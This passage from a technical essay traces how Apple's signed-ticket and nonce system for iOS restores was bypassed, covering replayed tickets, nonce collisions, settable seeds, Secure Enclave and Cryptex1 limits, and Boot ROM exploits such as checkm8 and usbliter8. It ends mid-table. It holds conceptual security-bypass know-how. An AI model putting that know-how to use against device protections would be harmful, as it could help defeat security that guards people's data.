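Apple added a nonce to the ticket with iOS 5, which should have made archives like Freeman's useless. Each of the phone's bootloaders generates a new nonce, a random number, every time it runs. During a restore, it runs nothing further until it receives a valid ticket containing that number. In *Downgrading iOS*, a talk at a jailbreakers' conference, iH8sn0w (2012) explained that a replay could now succeed only if the phone generated the same number as the one in the saved ticket.

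An owner's saved approval for version 7 therefore fails because its nonce doesn't match, even though everything else in it does. The iPhone Dev Team saw this effect in the first iOS 5 betas. In a statement reproduced in iClarified's *Apple is Aggressively Combating the Ability to Downgrade With SHSH Blobs* (2011), the group said Apple could now block or allow restores to a version by closing or reopening its signing window. Under the 2009 system, closing the window had stopped only people who had not saved an approval.

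But the server signs whatever number it receives. If an owner knows today which number the phone will produce in two years, Apple will sign version 7 with that number today. So the owner must not be able to predict the number or control what the phone derives it from, and the number must change with every restore. The phone must also reject any signature that doesn't cover the number. Each of these conditions failed on some iPhone or iPad between 2011 and 2018.

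Guessing the nonce was never practical. iH8sn0w showed the audience odds of one in 2^288, an 87-digit number. This seems to overstate the nonce's length, because a real ticket that axi0mX (2017) took apart in *apticket-nonce-checker* contains a nonce of 20 bytes, or 160 bits. That still allows about 1.5 × 10^48 values.

### Boot stages that did not demand a new ticket

In March 2012, iH8sn0w downgraded an iPad 2 from iOS 5.1 to 5.0.1 with saved signatures, according to iClarified's *iH8sn0w Finds Way To Downgrade A5 Devices!* (2012). That iPad's random number generator was working properly.

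An iPad requires a new nonce during a restore but not at an ordinary start, when it uses its stored ticket. iH8sn0w found a way to get an old ticket into storage without passing the restore check. The iOS 5 installation software continued even if it received no ticket, and it would write a saved ticket to storage if the ticket was packaged like any other image, such as the boot logo. At the next start, the iPad read the saved 5.0.1 ticket in place of its own and ran the 5.0.1 bootloader.

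Recovery Mode then left a second gap by accepting restore software of the same version as the stored ticket or later, without requiring a ticket for the nonce the iPad had just generated. The restore to 5.0.1 could then finish.

The iPhone Dev Team built a similar ability into its tool redsn0w. IBTimes UK's *Re-Restore iPhone 4S, New iPad, iPad 2 from iOS 5.x* reported that owners with saved signatures could upgrade or downgrade between iOS 5 versions, or reinstall the one they had. In *Where did my iOS 6 TSS data go?* Freeman attributed this to a nonce that the device never reset, although he had this second-hand. iH8sn0w's slides instead describe a stage that generated a new nonce but didn't require a ticket for it, which also let owners reuse saved signatures.

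Apple fixed this in iOS 6. Restores failed immediately if the installer supplied no ticket, and the software checked the type of each image before writing it to storage, to make sure it wasn't a ticket. Freeman wrote that by April 2013 Apple had fixed most mistakes of this kind in its newer versions.

The iPad 2 still had one way around the fix. It had originally run iOS 4.3, whose bootloaders do not support nonces, and its Boot ROM accepted saved per-file signatures. An owner who had kept the 4.3 signatures could avoid the iOS 6 checks by starting an old bootloader and using it to start the restore software of a saved iOS 5 version. Apple could not fix this with an update, because the weakness was in code it had already signed for that iPad. Freeman notes that this route mattered only for the iPad 2. Older devices had a Boot ROM flaw that made it unnecessary, and newer ones had never run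 iOS 4.

### Tickets with no nonce in them

On 32-bit devices running iOS 9, a ticket that contained no nonce passed the nonce check, because the software did not count a missing nonce as a mismatch. The iPhone Wiki says the bug existed in several versions but was exploitable only in iOS 9. axi0mX credits it to alitek123. The first public tool to use it, iDeviceReRestore, came out on April 2, 2017.

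It affected devices with A5 and A6 processors, from the iPad 2 and iPhone 4s to the iPhone 5c. Some owners had been waiting more than 17 months for a jailbreak that worked on a version Apple was still signing. They could now go back to an older version even if their device wasn't already jailbroken.

The tickets that worked were those that a program had requested from Apple without a nonce and that Apple's server had signed anyway. In axi0mX's examples, an iPhone 5 ticket for iOS 8.3 has a nonce and one for iOS 9.3.5 has none. A ticket read back from a phone after a normal installation would most likely contain a nonce, so the bug did not help owners who had only that kind.

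Correcting the comparison in later versions did not protect phones that ran them. iDownloadBlog's *Guide to futurerestore* lists any starting version as suitable if the owner starts the restore from DFU mode, a low-level recovery mode that runs directly from the Boot ROM. axi0mX adds that the owner also needs a saved per-file signature for the iOS 9 restore bootloader. The Boot ROM in these devices checks that signature but not a nonce, so the faulty iOS 9 code runs first and then accepts the faulty ticket. Apple could have prevented this by refusing to sign requests that had no nonce, but only while it was still signing iOS 9.

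### Phones that kept generating the same numbers

The iPhone 5s, released in 2013, had a different fault. Its software required a nonce and checked it correctly, but the phone generated a few values far too often. Jailbreakers call this a nonce collision.

In answers on The iPhone Wiki's *Prometheus* page, a developer known as tihmstar describes using a program to find the nonce that one iPhone 5s generated most often, then having Apple sign iOS 10.1.1 with that nonce while the signing window was open. Later, tihmstar only had to restart the phone repeatedly until it generated the same nonce.

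How long that takes depends on how skewed the generator is. Let p be the total probability of all the nonces for which the owner has saved tickets. One restart fails to produce any of them with probability 1 − p. If the restarts are independent, m of them in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^m, so

chance of a match in m restarts = 1 − (1 − p)^m

If a phone generates each of two particular nonces a tenth of the time, and the owner has a saved ticket for each, then p is 0.2 and the chance of a match within ten restarts is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 percent. The frequencies in this example and in the second row below are invented. The last two rows assume that the generator works properly and that the owner has a million saved tickets, each with a different nonce.

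| Generator and saved tickets | p | 10 restarts | 100 restarts | 1,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two values at 10% each, both saved | 0.2 | 89% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| One value at 1%, saved | 0.01 | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| Random 64-bit seed, a million saved | 5.4 × 10^−14 | 5.4 × 10^−13 | 5.4 × 10^−12 | 5.4 × 10^−11 |
| Uniform 160-bit nonce, a million saved | 6.8 × 10^−43 | 6.8 × 10^−42 | 6.8 × 10^−41 | 6.8 × 10^−40 |

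The table includes a row for a 64-bit seed because iPhones pick a random 64-bit seed and calculate the 160-bit nonce from it, so there are at most 2^64 different nonces. This greatly reduces the theoretical margin but makes no practical difference, because somebody with a million tickets who restarted the phone once a minute would still wait about 35 million years on average for a match.

In practice, waits on the iPhone 5s were closer to an evening. iDownloadBlog's *Possible downgrade to iOS 10.2 from iOS 10.2.1 for some users* suggested giving up if no match had appeared after a few hours. At one restart a minute, a nonce that comes up on 1 percent of restarts has an 84 percent chance of appearing within three hours.

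A fault this bad is also easy to detect. If the two most common values each appear 10 percent of the time, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one of them appears at least twice in 20 restarts. With a random 64-bit seed, the chance of any repeat in 20 restarts is about 1 in 10^17, so even one repeat makes it practically certain that the generator is broken. Apple could have run this test before shipping the phone.

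The collisions in Recovery Mode disappeared in iOS 10.2.1 but came back in the first beta of iOS 10.3, with the same two dominant values that iDownloadBlog's writer had seen on an iPhone 5s running 10.2. Perhaps Apple had started the beta from code that predated the fix. An owner stuck on 10.2.1 could therefore update to the beta, wait for a collision, and go back to 10.2, which had a jailbreak. tihmstar confirmed that this worked. A phone running 10.2.1 was only as well protected as the weakest version Apple would still sign for it, betas included.

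Saved tickets could also become useless by accident. The nonces that came up most often in iOS 9 were different from those in iOS 10, so tickets for the iOS 9 nonces stopped matching once the phone had moved to iOS 10, and p in the formula dropped to practically zero.

The documentation for *tsschecker*, a program that queries Apple's signing server, says that A7- and A8-generation chips repeat nonces in DFU mode on any version of iOS. The Boot ROM runs this mode, so Apple can't fix the problem on phones it has sold. iDownloadBlog lists no newer chips with the problem, and The iPhone Wiki's page on *futurerestore* puts the chance of a nonce collision on modern devices at practically zero.

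### A seed that a jailbroken phone could set

Anyone who can choose the nonce doesn't have to wait for the right one to come up by chance. The phone can keep its nonce seed in NVRAM, a small memory that holds settings while the power is off. If no seed is stored, the phone picks a random one. Storing the seed is presumably useful for over-the-air updates, where the phone requests a ticket while iOS is running and must still expect the same nonce after it restarts into the bootloader.

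On processors before the A12, the rest of the calculation used no secret at all. A few lines of code that Halo-Michael (2021) published show it for two groups of chips:

A7 to A9: nonce = SHA-1(seed)

A10 and A11: nonce = first 32 bytes of SHA-384(seed)

Anyone could therefore choose a seed, calculate the nonce on an ordinary computer, and ask Apple for a ticket containing it. Years later, the owner could put the seed into the phone's memory, and the phone would generate the matching nonce on the first restart, so p equals 1 in the formula. An owner who had saved a ticket for a nonce without knowing its seed couldn't do this, because a hash can't be reversed to recover the seed.

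tihmstar named this method Prometheus, along with the version that waits for collisions. iClarified's *Hacker Demonstrates Downgrade of iOS 9.3.5 to iOS 9.3.2?* (2016) covered the first public demonstration on September 6, 2016. Eight days later came futurerestore, a program that carries out the restore. It replays the saved ticket for the main processor and gets fresh approvals for the Secure Enclave and the modem, which have nonces of their own. At the end of that year tihmstar (2016), in *Downgrading iOS*, a talk in the program of the Chaos Computer Club's annual congress, presented Prometheus as the first way to downgrade a 64-bit device. The talk's description also called it the first method since the arrival of tickets that could work without a jailbreak or a bootloader exploit. The word "could" matters there, because only phones with collisions qualified.

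iDownloadBlog explains futurerestore as forging parts of Apple's verification. That gives it too much credit. The ticket is genuine, Apple signed it for that very phone, and every check on it gives the correct answer. The phone has simply generated an old number again.

Writing a chosen seed into the phone normally requires control of the kernel, so the phone must already be running a version with a known flaw. In iDownloadBlog's example, a phone is on iOS 13.5 and Apple signs only 14.5, so Apple's own tools can install only 14.5. With a jailbreak on 13.5 and a saved ticket for 14.3, the owner can install 14.3 instead and jailbreak that. Someone who has already updated to 14.5, and has no jailbreak for it, cannot go back to 14.3 even with a valid ticket. Prometheus was therefore much more useful for keeping control of a phone than for regaining it. It also let an out-of-date phone move up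 to a version with a known flaw, which online approval was supposed to prevent.

The method did not require a complete jailbreak. Siguza and tihmstar's *PhœnixNonce*, a program for 64-bit devices on iOS 9.3.4 and 9.3.5, only set the nonce. Some early jailbreaks had no way to set a seed, so owners had to add one, but according to iDownloadBlog's *How to set a generator with nonceEnabler on iOS 9 and 10*, nearly all newer jailbreaks include it.

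These jailbreaks also came with a default seed. The default in unc0ver is sixteen 1s in hexadecimal, and Electra, Chimera and Odyssey share another. Because the calculation used nothing specific to the phone, all phones with the same default seed and hash function had the same nonce. Two phones with random seeds should practically never send Apple the same nonce, so the repeats must have been obvious in the server's records, if Apple looked. The server could have refused the most common nonces, but owners could easily have switched to less common seeds. *tsschecker*'s documentation still used the sixteen 1s in an example for iOS 14.7.1.

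### Mixing in a secret from the chip

Apple changed the calculation itself with the A12 processor in 2018. Each Apple chip has a UID key, a secret number unique to it that software can use for encryption but cannot read. From the A12 on, the phone runs the seed through a key derived from this secret before hashing it. Jailbreakers call this nonce entangling. The iPhone Wiki's *AES Keys* and the *tsschecker* documentation describe the same two encryption steps:

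device key = AES-256 encryption of a fixed constant under the UID key

nonce = hash(AES-128 encryption of the seed under the device key)

The iPhone Wiki's *Nonce* seems to put the encryption after the hash. The encryption more likely comes first, as it also does in Apple's source file *nonce.h*. That file covers nonces that the kernel manages, such as those that control approvals for lists of trusted programs. It does not name the restore nonce, but it describes the same construction and explains its purpose.

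Apple's notes describe an attacker who holds a ticket that was once valid, knows the raw nonce value behind it, and can run ordinary programs on the device. Apple wants that knowledge to be useless, so only the kernel can write the stored seed. At startup the kernel copies the seed into memory that the hardware then locks against changes, and when it evaluates a ticket it repeats the encryption and the hash. To cancel an approval, the kernel sets a flag, and the device generates a new seed at the next start. This design looks sound against the attacker Apple describes, but the rule that only the kernel may write the seed does not stop a jailbreaker who controls the kernel.

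With entangling, the seed of sixteen 1s now gives a different nonce on each device, and nobody can work out that nonce without the device's own chip. A ticket for the old, shared nonce of a popular seed will not match on an A12 phone. With a default seed, a central archive like Freeman's could still request usable tickets for an A11 phone from its ECID alone, but for an A12 phone it first needs the nonce, which only the phone can supply.

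Owners found that they could read that number. On a given phone, a given seed still produces the same nonce every time, because the UID key and the constant never change. *The unfortunate state of iOS downgrading*, by turn1pwastaken, reproduces an explanation by Cryptic, one of futurerestore's later developers. According to Cryptic, jailbreakers got around entangling by setting a seed, reading the resulting nonce, and saving a ticket for that nonce. m1stadev adds in *Short guide on how to get a generator-apnonce pair* that an owner needs to get the pair only once, because the same seed and nonce work for every later release.

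Reading the pair doesn't require a jailbreak either. qtlunya published a tool, *getnonce*, that reads it from an unmodified phone, including A12 models. Apple could make the seed harder to read, but it can hardly hide the nonce, because the phone has to give the nonce to the installer to include in the request. An owner without a jailbreak can therefore save good tickets for years and hope someone later finds a way to set the seed.

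Entangling made the nonce impossible to predict without the phone, but an owner could still make the phone produce the same nonce again, which is what a replay requires. To prevent this, Apple would have to store the seed where even a compromised kernel cannot rewrite it, or have the phone permanently discard it after each restore.

The nonce is harder to repeat in other parts of the phone. Cryptic writes that the Secure Enclave has no stored setting that lets an owner choose its nonce, so every restore needs a fresh approval for its firmware. With iOS 16, Apple added Cryptex1, a component that contains most of the system's shared libraries and has its own nonce, and nobody knew how to preserve that nonce's seed across restarts. Owners of A12 and newer phones could still make the main processor repeat its nonce, but after iOS 16 this rarely let them install the version they wanted.

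## Separate tickets for the Secure Enclave, the modem and Cryptex1

An iPhone contains several processors besides the one that runs iOS, and Apple approves the firmware for many of them separately. A restore needs more than one of these approvals, so owners who learned to repeat the main processor's nonce could reuse only one of them.

The iPhone Wiki lists three tickets, for the main processor, the Secure Enclave and the modem. Each part's own bootloader generates the nonce for its ticket. Newer phones need additional tickets. In January 2019, libimobiledevice, an open-source project whose tools can restore iPhones without iTunes, added a separate signing request for a component code-named Yonkers. Cryptex1, introduced with iOS 16, also needs a ticket, although it is a set of disk images rather than a chip.

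| Part | What it does | Can an owner make its nonce repeat? |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor | Runs iOS | Yes, with a way to set the nonce seed |
| Secure Enclave | Protects encryption keys, fingerprint data and face data | No, it has no stored seed to set |
| Modem | Connects to the cellular network | No known way |
| Cryptex1 | Holds Safari and most system libraries | Only on A11 and older chips, through a Boot ROM flaw |

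If nobody can replay a part's old ticket, that part has to run firmware that Apple signs on the day of the restore. Installing an old system version v works only if

for every part, at least one version that can still get approval is compatible with v

where "can still get approval" means that Apple signs it now or that the owner can replay a ticket for it. Take the owner who saved a ticket for version 7 and wants to use it when Apple signs only version 9. The main processor can have version 7, but the Secure Enclave and the modem can have only version 9. The restore then depends on whether Apple's engineers happened to leave the version 9 firmware able to work with a version 7 system.

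### New Secure Enclave firmware under an old system

The Secure Enclave has its own Boot ROM. When the phone starts, the main processor passes the Secure Enclave a copy of sepOS, the Secure Enclave's operating system, and this Boot ROM checks the copy's hash and signature before running it. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, if the signature is invalid, the Secure Enclave stays unusable until the chip resets. Taking over the main processor doesn't bypass the check, because the Secure Enclave runs it. *SEP Information*, a short guide for people attempting downgrades, says owners have no control over sepOS even with checkm8, a flaw in the main Boot ROM of chips up to the A11.

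According to the guide, the Secure Enclave firmware from iOS 12.4.4 worked with systems back to 11.3 on devices with an A7 or A8 chip. On newer devices, the firmware from 13.3 worked only back to 13.0, so owners could not use even a valid ticket for iOS 12. Face ID failed on every system older than 13.3, but Touch ID still worked on 13.0, at least on the iPhone 6s, which the guide mentions as tested.

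Newer Secure Enclave and modem firmware sometimes worked with an older iOS. PiunikaWeb (2021) reported that the firmware from iOS 14.7 was compatible with 14.3, which made downgrading to 14.3 possible. In 2022, compatibility depended on the phone. With firmware from iOS 15.4, an iPhone X lost Face ID on 15.3.1 and older, while the iPhone 8, which has the same A11 chip but uses Touch ID, worked normally back to 14.3.

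The structure of sepOS may explain why one feature fails while the rest keep working. Asahi Linux's *Secure Enclave Processor (SEP)*, written by developers bringing Linux to Apple's Macs, describes the Secure Enclave and the main processor as communicating through a mailbox and occasional shared buffers. sepOS seems to consist of many separate applications. If Apple changes the messages that the face recognition application accepts, an older iOS would send it the wrong ones, but fingerprint recognition could still work.

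The limit applied even to a phone with a broken Face ID module, because the Secure Enclave also handles data encryption and the phone cannot start without compatible firmware.

Saved tickets therefore had an expiration date that nobody could look up in advance. A ticket for the main processor became useless once Apple stopped signing the last Secure Enclave firmware that worked with the ticket's version. The community guide *Restoring with blobs using FutureRestore*, from ios.cfw.guide, tells owners to check a compatibility chart first, because a mismatch can leave the phone restarting endlessly or unable to activate.

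The same limit protected users, because someone who rolled iOS back to exploit an old kernel flaw still had to install the newest sepOS, so the processor that protects the keys kept its latest fixes. Starting with the A10, the Secure Enclave also derives some keys from the hash of the running sepOS. Apple uses those keys to help keep passcode-protected data inaccessible if someone makes critical system changes without the user's authorization, and to verify the sepOS version in requests to certain Apple services.

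### The modem

Each modem ticket is for one modem. To save a valid ticket, *tsschecker* needs the modem's serial number as well as the phone's ECID. The program can also leave the modem out of a signing check, so it can report a version as signed even though a cellular phone still couldn't install it.

Modem firmware limited downgrades less often than the Secure Enclave did. The futurerestore developer Cryptic, in the explanation that turn1pwastaken reproduces, says that updates to the phone's separate chips rarely broke compatibility with an older iOS. But owners who had removed the Secure Enclave limit then ran into the modem limit.

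They removed it with turdus merula, a tool that exploits the Secure Enclave on devices with A9 and A10 chips. The tool needs no compatible Secure Enclave firmware, so it can in principle install any iOS version those devices ever supported, according to iDownloadBlog's *New turdus merula SEP exploit-based firmware downgrading tool now available*. Owners without a saved ticket can do this too, but they then have to connect the device to a computer every time it starts. The tool also has to install the latest modem firmware available for the device, according to ios.cfw.guide's *Using turdus merula (Linux)*. The tool's list of known problems includes one modem, the MDM9645, whose latest firmware is incompatible with iOS 10. Owners can avoid this problem by choosing iOS 11 or later.

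The iPhone Wiki's *Blackbird Exploit* covers a flaw in the Secure Enclave's Boot ROM on A8, A9 and A10 chips. An attacker also needs an exploit for the main processor's boot code, because the flaw can be used only while the Secure Enclave is at the earliest stage of its startup.

### Cryptex1

Apple first used cryptexes, the sealed disk images behind Cryptex1, to load extra software onto its research iPhones. In iOS 16, it moved part of the ordinary system into two of them. One holds Safari and related apps, and the other holds system frameworks and the shared library cache, according to the conference slides *OBTS v7.0 RSR Hell*. Nearly every program on the phone uses those libraries.

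Apple made the move so that it could fix flaws in Safari and the system libraries faster, without a full update. It did this at first through Rapid Security Responses and, since iOS 26.1, through Background Security Improvements. Calif's *Reverse engineering Apple’s silent security fixes* analyzed the first Background Security Improvement, which Apple released on March 17, 2026. The download for one iPhone was 26.5 megabytes, compared with 3 to 17 gigabytes for a full update. The phone patches its disk images and requests a new Cryptex1 ticket from Apple's server. The main ticket and the sealed volume it covers don't change.

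Macs have the same component, and Apple documents how they check it. The Cryptex1 ticket lists the measurements of the disk images. The Mac's policy file holds a hash of that ticket, and the kernel checks the ticket against that hash at startup. The policy file also contains a 64-bit counter that increases with each software update or background fix to protect against replay.

For people downgrading iPhones, Cryptex1 was one more part that had to be current, because nobody could carry its nonce seed across a restart. Unlike a modem, a set of system libraries rarely works with any system but its own. When 16.3.1 was the current version, Cryptic reported these results from combining its Cryptex1 with older systems:

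| System version | Result with Cryptex1 from 16.3.1 |
|---|---|
| 16.0 to 16.1.2 | The phone does not start |
| 16.2 | The phone starts but freezes at the country selection screen during setup |

Cryptic expected downgrades to keep working only between neighboring patch versions, such as from 16.3.1 to 16.3. The Secure Enclave and modem firmware blocked downgrades to iOS 15, even though iOS 15 doesn't have Cryptex1. iDownloadBlog's *Apple stops signing iOS 15.6 RC* relayed a warning that iOS 16 firmware for these two parts was incompatible with every earlier system, and that attempts to downgrade would end in failed restores, failed activation or endless restarts.

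On an A12 phone, Cryptex1 therefore blocked downgrades to older versions of iOS 16, and the Secure Enclave and the modem blocked downgrades to anything earlier. Apple may not have planned this, since Cryptex1 has an obvious purpose unrelated to downgrades. Devices too old for iOS 16 were unaffected. Their newest firmware still came from iOS 15, so their owners could keep using saved tickets.

### Downgrades since iOS 16

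Owners of A11 and older devices recovered some of what they had lost. Cryptic, writing as Cryptiiiic, later announced in *TSSChecker v438(Cryptex Blobs)* that *tsschecker* could save Cryptex1 tickets. Apple had mixed a device-specific secret into the Cryptex1 nonce even on A10 and A11 chips, where the main nonce has no such protection, so an owner needs a jailbreak to work out the right value. Using the saved ticket requires checkm8, which doesn't work on the A12 or later chips.

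LukeZGD's *Downgrade and dualboot status of almost all iOS devices* lists the restores that were possible on May 12, 2026. Owners of an iPhone 8 or iPhone X with saved tickets could restore iOS 16.6 and its patch releases. Advanced users could also restore those phones to versions from 14.3 through 15, so the earlier warning that iOS 16 firmware worked with nothing older was slightly too strong. On those versions, however, text messages, VPN connections and Face ID may stop working, and iOS 14.2 and older don't work at all. A12 and newer devices could be restored only to versions Apple was signing, and all saved tickets for them were "currently useless."

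A month later researchers published usbliter8, an exploit for the main Boot ROM of A12 and A13 chips. It lets someone with physical access to the device bypass signature checks and start modified system software, but according to 9to5Mac it does not compromise the Secure Enclave. In July, Elcomsoft's *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026) described a version for the A12 that accepts unsigned boot images and works with existing restore tools. Elcomsoft, which sells software for extracting data from phones, does not describe a completed downgrade.

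The new exploit, usbliter8, should weaken the Cryptex1 limit, at least on the A12. On a Mac the kernel enforces the Cryptex1 check, and if iPhones work the same way, someone who controls how the kernel starts can remove the check. The Secure Enclave is harder to get around because it still checks sepOS with its own Boot ROM. Unless somebody breaks that too, an old system on an A12 phone will have to run with the Secure Enclave firmware Apple currently signs, and will have the same kinds of failures that iPhone X owners have seen. usbliter8 does not cover the A14 or newer chips.

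### When one approval is missing

On July 9, 2026, owners of some very old devices found they could no longer restore them. Apple was still signing the iOS versions involved, from iOS 6 to iOS 10. It had stopped signing only the modem firmware that went with them, as MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Ability to Restore iPhone 5c, iPad Mini, and More [Updated]* (2026) reported.

The original iPad mini shows the effect most clearly because Apple sold it with and without a modem. Owners of the Wi-Fi model could reinstall iOS 9.3.5, but owners of the cellular model could not. Devices that were already running kept working. Before Apple fixed the problem, one reader called it proof that Apple could turn a device "into a brick" by preventing a restore it needed. Apple resumed signing modem firmware for all the affected devices the same day, so the interruption was probably a mistake.

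A restore needs every ticket at once, so it fails if any one is missing. This protects against attackers, since a flaw in how the main processor handles its nonce gives them only one of the tickets they need. It can also hurt owners, because a lapse in one signing list blocks a restore that Apple means to allow. If Apple wants to reopen an older version after a bad update, it has to reopen the matching firmware for every part, or know that the newer firmware works with the older system.

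Finding out which combinations work takes testing. With four separately approved parts and ten releases of each, there are 10,000 possible combinations, and Apple ships ten of them. If Apple promised only that the newest Secure Enclave, modem and Cryptex1 firmware would work with each of the nine previous systems, it would have to test nine more combinations at every release, on every device model. Apple has little reason to do this for versions it doesn't want people to install, so jailbreakers have made the compatibility charts themselves, largely by trying combinations and seeing what broke.

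## The boot ROM and the exploits that bypass the ticket check

An owner who replays a saved ticket still needs one with Apple's signature and a matching nonce. A flaw in the Boot ROM can make both requirements irrelevant, because the Boot ROM is the code that performs the first check.

*The One Weird Trick SecureROM Hates* (Todesco, 2019) describes Apple's Boot ROM as a cut-down version of iBoot. The Boot ROM loads the first bootloader from the phone's storage or, in DFU mode, over a USB cable, which lets an owner revive a phone whose stored bootloader is damaged. It checks the bootloader's signature in both cases.

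Suppose an attacker finds a bug that gives them control of the processor while it is running the Boot ROM. For a modified bootloader, verify(public key, file, signature) would still return "no," but the attacker can make the processor skip that function or ignore its answer. The modified bootloader then starts, skips its own check on the kernel, and starts a modified kernel. A ticket issued for a different phone would work, and so would a made-up one. Elcomsoft describes phones in this state accepting an image with the right format and an invalid signature, then running it exactly like a genuine one.

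Nobody can alter the Boot ROM, so an attacker can't leave anything behind in it and Apple can't fix its flaws. Closing the signing window doesn't help, because a phone that ignores signatures can run firmware without a new one. Only the processors that check their own firmware, such as the Secure Enclave, still reject unsigned firmware.

### Why a restart usually ends the attack

The iPhone 3GS, the first phone with personalization, went on sale with a known Boot ROM flaw that Apple had not had time to fix, according to The iPhone Wiki. A modified bootloader in the phone's storage made the exploit permanent by triggering the flaw at every start. Installing that bootloader required a second flaw, in a copy of iBoot that Apple had signed for that phone, so Hotz's website collected signatures for an old iBSS.

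Apple fixed the Boot ROM flaw by changing the chip, so phones already sold kept the old code. New 3GS units began to arrive with a revised Boot ROM in October 2009, four months after the launch, according to MacRumors' *Apple Modifies Boot ROM on Revised iPhone 3GS Models to Hinder Jailbreaking* (2009). This was apparently the first time Apple had quietly revised the Boot ROM of a model already in production.

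The exploits limera1n, checkm8 and usbliter8 work over USB and change only the phone's working memory. After a restart, the Boot ROM runs as Apple wrote it and rejects the modified software, so the owner has to connect the phone and run the exploit again. Jailbreakers call this a tethered jailbreak.

### limera1n

Hotz released limera1n on October 9, 2010, according to The iPhone Wiki's *limera1n*. The exploit worked on the iPhone 3GS, the third-generation iPod touch and every device with the A4 chip, including the iPhone 4 and the first iPad. It let owners load an unsigned iBoot, so 3GS owners no longer needed a saved signature for a flawed iBoot. It also worked on 3GS units with the revised Boot ROM, in which Apple had fixed an earlier flaw but left this one, presumably without knowing about it.

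The iPhone Wiki's *limera1n Exploit* explains that limera1n was tethered by itself. Hotz's tool added a kernel exploit by another developer, comex, which let the jailbreak survive restarts.

These devices had no Secure Enclave, so the passcode was almost the only protection for the owner's data against the exploit. In 2013, the security firm Trail of Bits used the exploit to reach user data by trying passcodes until one worked, according to its *Tethered jailbreaks are back*. Trail of Bits also notes that Apple never released an iPhone 4 with a corrected Boot ROM.

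According to the iPhone Wiki's *Bootrom 574.4*, the A4's boot ROM code was compiled before June 2009, between the first two betas of iPhone OS 3.0. The first iPad, which used the chip, reached stores in April 2010. A chip that has to resist attack for ten years in customers' hands therefore needs code that can withstand somewhat more than ten years of new attack techniques.

### checkm8

For almost nine years after limera1n, the only new public Boot ROM exploit was alloc8, in 2017, which worked only on the iPhone 3GS. Its developer, axi0mX, then published checkm8 on September 27, 2019. It worked on the A5 through A11 chips, which meant every iPhone from the 4S to the X, along with various iPads, Apple TVs and Apple Watches. The Register's *Got a pre-A12 iPhone?* (2019) reports axi0mX's estimate that hundreds of millions of devices were affected.

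The flaw, in the USB code, was a use-after-free, a common kind of bug in which a program keeps using a block of memory after releasing it. The Boot ROM is a cut-down version of iBoot, so both had the bug. Apple fixed it in iBoot in the summer of 2018, during the iOS 12 betas, but could not update the Boot ROM. Anyone who compared the old and new versions of iBoot could see where to look in the Boot ROM, and axi0mX found the bug by studying the fix.

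Chips from the A12 on had a corrected boot ROM. But Apple was still selling the iPhone 8, and Trail of Bits thought it unlikely that Apple would pay for new chip masks, the templates used in manufacturing, to fix a phone that old. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for the vulnerability coordination center CERT/CC, concluded that only replacing the device guaranteed immunity. They also noted that the attack requires physical possession of the device and a cable to a computer at startup, and that a restart removes the changes.

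In an interview with the journalist Dan Goodin carried by ZEUS News, axi0mX said that checkm8 doesn't affect the Secure Enclave, so someone who finds or steals an iPhone 6 or later can't use the exploit to read its data without the passcode. The iPhone 5c and older models have no Secure Enclave, so an attacker can use the exploit to find their passcodes quickly.

On the day checkm8 was released, MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) reported that jailbreakers expected it to allow downgrades without saved signatures or tickets. Such downgrades took a while to become practical. iDownloadBlog's *Semaphorin checkm8-based tethered downgrade and jailbreak tool gets support* covers one tool that performs them on certain devices. Its developers called their first release a "flop."

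Apple could still change the software around the flaw. The checkra1n jailbreak team found that iOS 14 changed the Secure Enclave's software on the A10 and later chips. A phone that had started from DFU mode now crashed when the Secure Enclave received a request to decrypt user data. On the A10, the team could disable this defense using blackbird, the flaw in the Secure Enclave's own Boot ROM, but it was not sure the same would work on the A11.

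### usbliter8

The A12 fixed the flaw that checkm8 exploited but introduced another. Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026), published by a Barcelona company on June 18, describes an exploit for the A12 and A13 and for two Apple Watch chips, the S4 and S5. Affected iPhones include the XS, XR and 11. The A12X and A12Z, used in iPads, also have the flaw, according to Elcomsoft, but the published exploit does not support them.

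The A12 and A13 exploit depends on two faults. The USB controller, a Synopsys design, can use the wrong memory address and write outside the area set aside for it. A protection unit should confine the controller to that area, but on these chips the Boot ROM leaves the unit in a mode that lets every write through. An attacker can then overwrite the Boot ROM's working data and take control.

Either precaution would have prevented this. On the A11, Apple's USB driver resets the controller's position after every packet, which happens to cancel the error. The A14 and later chips appear to configure the protection unit correctly. The A11 is therefore immune to usbliter8 but vulnerable to checkm8, while the reverse is true of the A12. The A13's extra defenses against memory corruption made the exploit more complicated but didn't stop it.

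To use usbliter8, an attacker needs physical access to the phone and a small microcontroller board, which sends USB traffic that an ordinary computer's port can't produce. The published exploit makes its changes in working memory, so they should disappear when the phone restarts. Apple told SecurityWeek (*New Exploit Bypasses Apple’s Boot Defenses, Affects Millions of iPhones*) that usbliter8 gives no direct access to files, photos or messages, and that phones with an A14 or newer chip and all Macs are unaffected. Paradigm Shift says the exploit doesn't break the Secure Enclave, but warns that it gives attackers more ways to target the enclave.

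The A12 has one defense that looks designed for this situation. Each chip has a set of hardware flags, the Boot Progress Register, that record how the device started, and nothing can clear a flag once it is set. Apple says that from the A12 on, the Boot ROM sets a flag before it enters DFU mode, and the Secure Enclave uses the register to limit access to user data. An attacker who gets in through DFU mode should therefore be unable to hide it, because the flag is already set.

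| | limera1n | checkm8 | usbliter8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public since | October 9, 2010 | September 27, 2019 | June 18, 2026 |
| Main chips affected | iPhone 3GS chip, A4 | A5 to A11 | A12, A13 |
| Chips introduced | 2009 to 2010 | 2011 to 2017 | 2018 to 2019 |
| Access needed | Device in hand, USB | Device in hand, USB | Device in hand, USB, microcontroller board |
| Survives a restart | Only with a further exploit | No | Apparently not |
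| Still protected | Data behind a strong passcode | Data behind the Secure Enclave, on devices that have one | Data behind the Secure Enclave |

Most of what stayed protected is the owner's data, and only from people without the passcode. CERT/CC gave checkm8 a base severity score of only 5.6 out of 10, on a scale that gives a flaw a lower score when the attacker needs physical access to the device. That makes sense for threats to phone users but not for threats to personalization, where the attacker is often the owner. The owner knows the passcode, has the device for years, and can tolerate connecting a cable at each restart, as could anyone with a smuggled AI chip in a server rack.

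### How long each chip lasted

The table shows the time from the day Apple first sold a device with each chip to the day an exploit for its boot ROM became public.

| Chip | First device | On sale | Exploit | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
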